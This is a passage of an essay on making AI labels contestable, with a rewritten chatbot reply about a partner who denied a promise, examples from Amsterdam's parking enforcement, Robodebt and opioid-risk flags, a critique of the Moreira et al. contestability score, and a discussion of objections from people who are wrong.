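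Ibrahim and colleagues describe a less demanding version, in which a system explains alternatives only when its confidence falls below a threshold. That works for a well-calibrated classifier but would fail for a chatbot that is confidently wrong. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose having a second AI play devil's advocate and show the user the disagreement, but they did not test this on anyone.

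Listing rival interpretations has drawbacks. Three interpretations given equal space can look equally likely even when one is far more probable. The model also writes the whole list, so a possibility missing from its training data will probably be missing from the list. Someone in danger may pick the most comforting interpretation. A system can reduce these problems by stating which interpretation the evidence best supports and by asking the user whether any of them fits.

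Asking questions before applying a label does more to keep an interpretation open, because the answers can change which label is right. A chatbot that first asks what the partner actually said might learn that he was half asleep when she mentioned the wedding. Questions may also help people reason for themselves. In a 2023 study by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, people judged arguments more accurately when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment or gave no feedback. But questions take time, and several in a row can feel like an interrogation, particularly to someone who came for comfort.

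### A chatbot reply about a partner, rewritten

The following invented reply to the woman whose partner denied his promise is typical of the confident style:

> You're describing gaslighting. He made you a promise, and now he's denying it to make you doubt your own memory. That's emotional abuse, and people who do this rarely change. You deserve better. You should seriously consider whether you're safe with him.

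A more open reply could read:

> It's upsetting when someone denies a promise you remember. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you why he did. He may have forgotten, or agreed without really listening. You may each remember the conversation in your own favour, as people often do. Or he may remember it and be lying to get out of the wedding. Do you have any messages from around then, or did your sister hear him say he'd come? Gaslighting is when someone keeps trying to make you distrust your own memory, and one argument can't show that. I'd be more worried if he often did this. Does he often deny things you can prove, or call you crazy when you bring them up? Are you ever afraid of how he'll react, or does he control your money or stop you seeing people? If so, I'd encourage you to talk to a domestic abuse helpline, whatever the truth about the wedding. You can call even if you aren't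 sure it's abuse.

The original presents the partner's motive as a fact, although the woman reported only his denial. The rewrite acknowledges her distress without endorsing her explanation, and it makes clear how little evidence the chatbot has. It then offers several readings, including one she had no word for, which is that both of them remember the quarrel in their own favour. It still includes deliberate lying, because leaving it out would be as one-sided as assuming it.

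The question about messages and her sister gives her something to check besides her memory, without suggesting that she confront her partner with proof, which could be dangerous if he is violent. The second paragraph keeps the word "gaslighting" but defines it and describes the behaviour that would fit, so she can judge for herself whether it applies. Her partner's denial alone no longer counts as confirmation. The rewrite also drops the claim that such people rarely change, because nothing she had written supported it.

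The original mentions safety only as a consequence of the label, so if she rejected the label she might ignore the warning too. In the rewrite, the question about danger is separate and concrete. This also answers the objection that hedging can hide a clear warning, because the reply is tentative about a motive nobody can see but direct about what to do if she is afraid. If she had written that he once choked her, a good reply would open with that, call it violence and urge her to get help, without listing innocent explanations.

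The rewrite is more than three times as long as the original, and some readers will stop before the last paragraph. A trial would need to measure whether women in danger contact a helpline as often after reading the rewrite as after reading the blunter original, and whether women in ordinary quarrels become less certain of their partners' guilt.

### Reviewers who can change the label

An objection achieves nothing unless someone has the power to act on it. Amsterdam added that power to its automated parking enforcement after launch. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), a doctoral thesis on public AI systems, describes the city's use of cars that photograph number plates and check whether drivers have paid. The city later realised that some unpaid stops were legitimate, such as when a driver was unloading at the kerb. It added a human inspector who reviews the photographs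 before a fine is sent, and a web page where drivers can see the photographs and object.

The page works because people can see the evidence and object to it in the same place, and because somebody can cancel the fine. By contrast, Alfrink describes a display at Amsterdam's charging stations that told drivers why their electric cars were charging slowly. It left many of them dissatisfied, partly because they could do nothing about the speed.

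For a route for contesting decisions to work, an organisation needs a policy on what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review they will get, according to a scheme by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues that *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises. The article also argues that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, so that the person contesting it does not have to prove it wrong. Under Robodebt, the burden fell on the people affected, who had to look for old payslips.

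An appeal can easily be a formality, particularly if the reviewer starts from the disputed label. Reviewers are as prone to anchoring as anyone else, so it would help if they read the person's account and evidence and recorded a view before seeing the AI's label or score. An auditor can test the procedure by mixing in cases where the right answer is known. If reviewers overturn only 2 of 20 labels that the auditor knows are wrong, the appeal is mostly a formality. Both the review and the test take staff time, and the organisation may not want to know the test's result.

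When someone disputes an AI system's label, a record of the dispute should appear wherever the label does. Otherwise, a patient who convinces one doctor that her opioid flag is wrong has to start again at the next hospital. The record should include her evidence, such as a letter from her clinic confirming that she saw four doctors because of staff changes. A note saying only that she "disputes her opioid flag" could make matters worse, because some doctors will take it as a sign of drug-seeking.

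Once a reviewer accepts an objection, the system should recalculate the score and send the correction to everyone who received the old one. The GDPR already requires a similar notification in most cases when personal data is corrected. An automatic recalculation would have helped Rodríguez more than his coordinator's admission of the mistake did. Putting an expiry date on labels would limit the damage when a correction doesn't reach everyone, but correct assessments would also have to be repeated.

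Objections can also reveal a faulty rule if someone groups them by cause. If Robodebt's managers had done this with complaints, they would have seen that many were about income averaging.

### Frameworks for contestable AI

Several frameworks try to combine such features. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed one, contestable diagnostics, in 2020. They argue that patients can contest an AI's diagnosis effectively only if they can get information about the data it used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the system and the health professionals. Under this framework, the patient with the kidney stone could ask whether her record includes another person's prescriptions, whether the score runs high for people with several illnesses, how often it is wrong, and whether her doctor had formed his own view. But the framework does not by itself oblige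 anyone to change the flag.

Alfrink defines contestability more broadly, as openness and responsiveness to dispute. His framework covers features of the system, including explanations, controls, safeguards, human review and tools that let outsiders inspect it. It also covers practices around the system, such as quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties. He includes the design stage because a person who objects to a single fine can't easily challenge the policy behind it. He developed these ideas through a literature review, design workshops and interviews with civil servants.

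Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, try to put a number on contestability. Their Contestability Assessment Score divides a system's mark for each of eight properties by the maximum mark, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

CAS = Σ (weight × mark ÷ maximum mark)

The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The main example is a hospital system that checks chest X-rays for disease and highlights suspicious areas.

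| Property | Mark | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 1 of 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Traceability (records of what happened) | 6 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards against retaliation or harm | 1 of 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity (whether disputes lead to updates) | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
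| Ease of contestation | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 25 of 50 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.551 |

Moreira and colleagues estimate that easy changes by the hospital would raise the score to 0.622, and that more demanding ones would raise it to 0.927. The second figure seems to contain an error, because it includes the full 0.120 for openness although the listed mark is still 1 of 2. That mark is worth 0.060, which would make the total 0.867.

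The checklist is useful for finding gaps, but the total score can be misleading. In the example, the system scores more than half even though only clinicians can challenge it and patients have no appeal. Safeguards that Moreira and colleagues call minimal get full marks because that scale has only two values. Openness and ease together have a weight of 0.19, so a system that nobody could contest might still score 0.81. A hospital would do better to require a working way for patients to contest the system, however well it scores on other properties. Moreira and colleagues' mathematical definition of contestability includes a term that would help, the success rate of whichever group succeeds least often, but the score omits it.

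No one has yet tested whether these frameworks get wrong labels corrected in real disputes. The X-ray system is an illustration. Amsterdam's parking page handles real objections, but it is a single case with no comparison group. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* concedes that practices of contesting AI are still easier to imagine or propose than to observe. A hospital group could test a framework by introducing an appeal route at some sites before others, then checking a random sample of flags at every site. Sampling would also catch wrong flags that nobody had disputed.

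### Objections from people who are wrong

Any process that helps people remove false labels also gives others a chance to remove true ones. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients for opioid misuse, 30 of them correctly, and all 100 object. If reviewers accept every objection, they remove all 30 correct flags. If they ask for evidence, perhaps 60 of the 70 wrongly flagged patients can provide it, while 3 of the 30 correctly flagged patients give a convincing false story. Reviewers then remove 63 flags, 3 of them wrongly, and leave 10 false flags in place.

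Demanding more proof would catch some of those 3 but would also leave more honest patients with a flag, especially those whose clinics answer letters slowly. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. A hospital might reasonably ask for more proof before it deletes a flag than before it lets a doctor give one closely supervised dose to a patient in severe pain. It can also mark a flag as disputed while it checks, so that neither side gains by delaying.

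Chatbots face the same problem without documents or reviewers. A user who wants a particular diagnosis can keep objecting until the model provides it, so a model should change its answer in response to new evidence, not insistence. Rival interpretations can also be misused. A partner who really is abusive could read the rewritten reply, point to the line about forgetting and tell the woman that even the chatbot agrees with him. Whatever he remembers about the wedding, the reply gives her some protection because it includes a question about a pattern of behaviour and information on where to find help.
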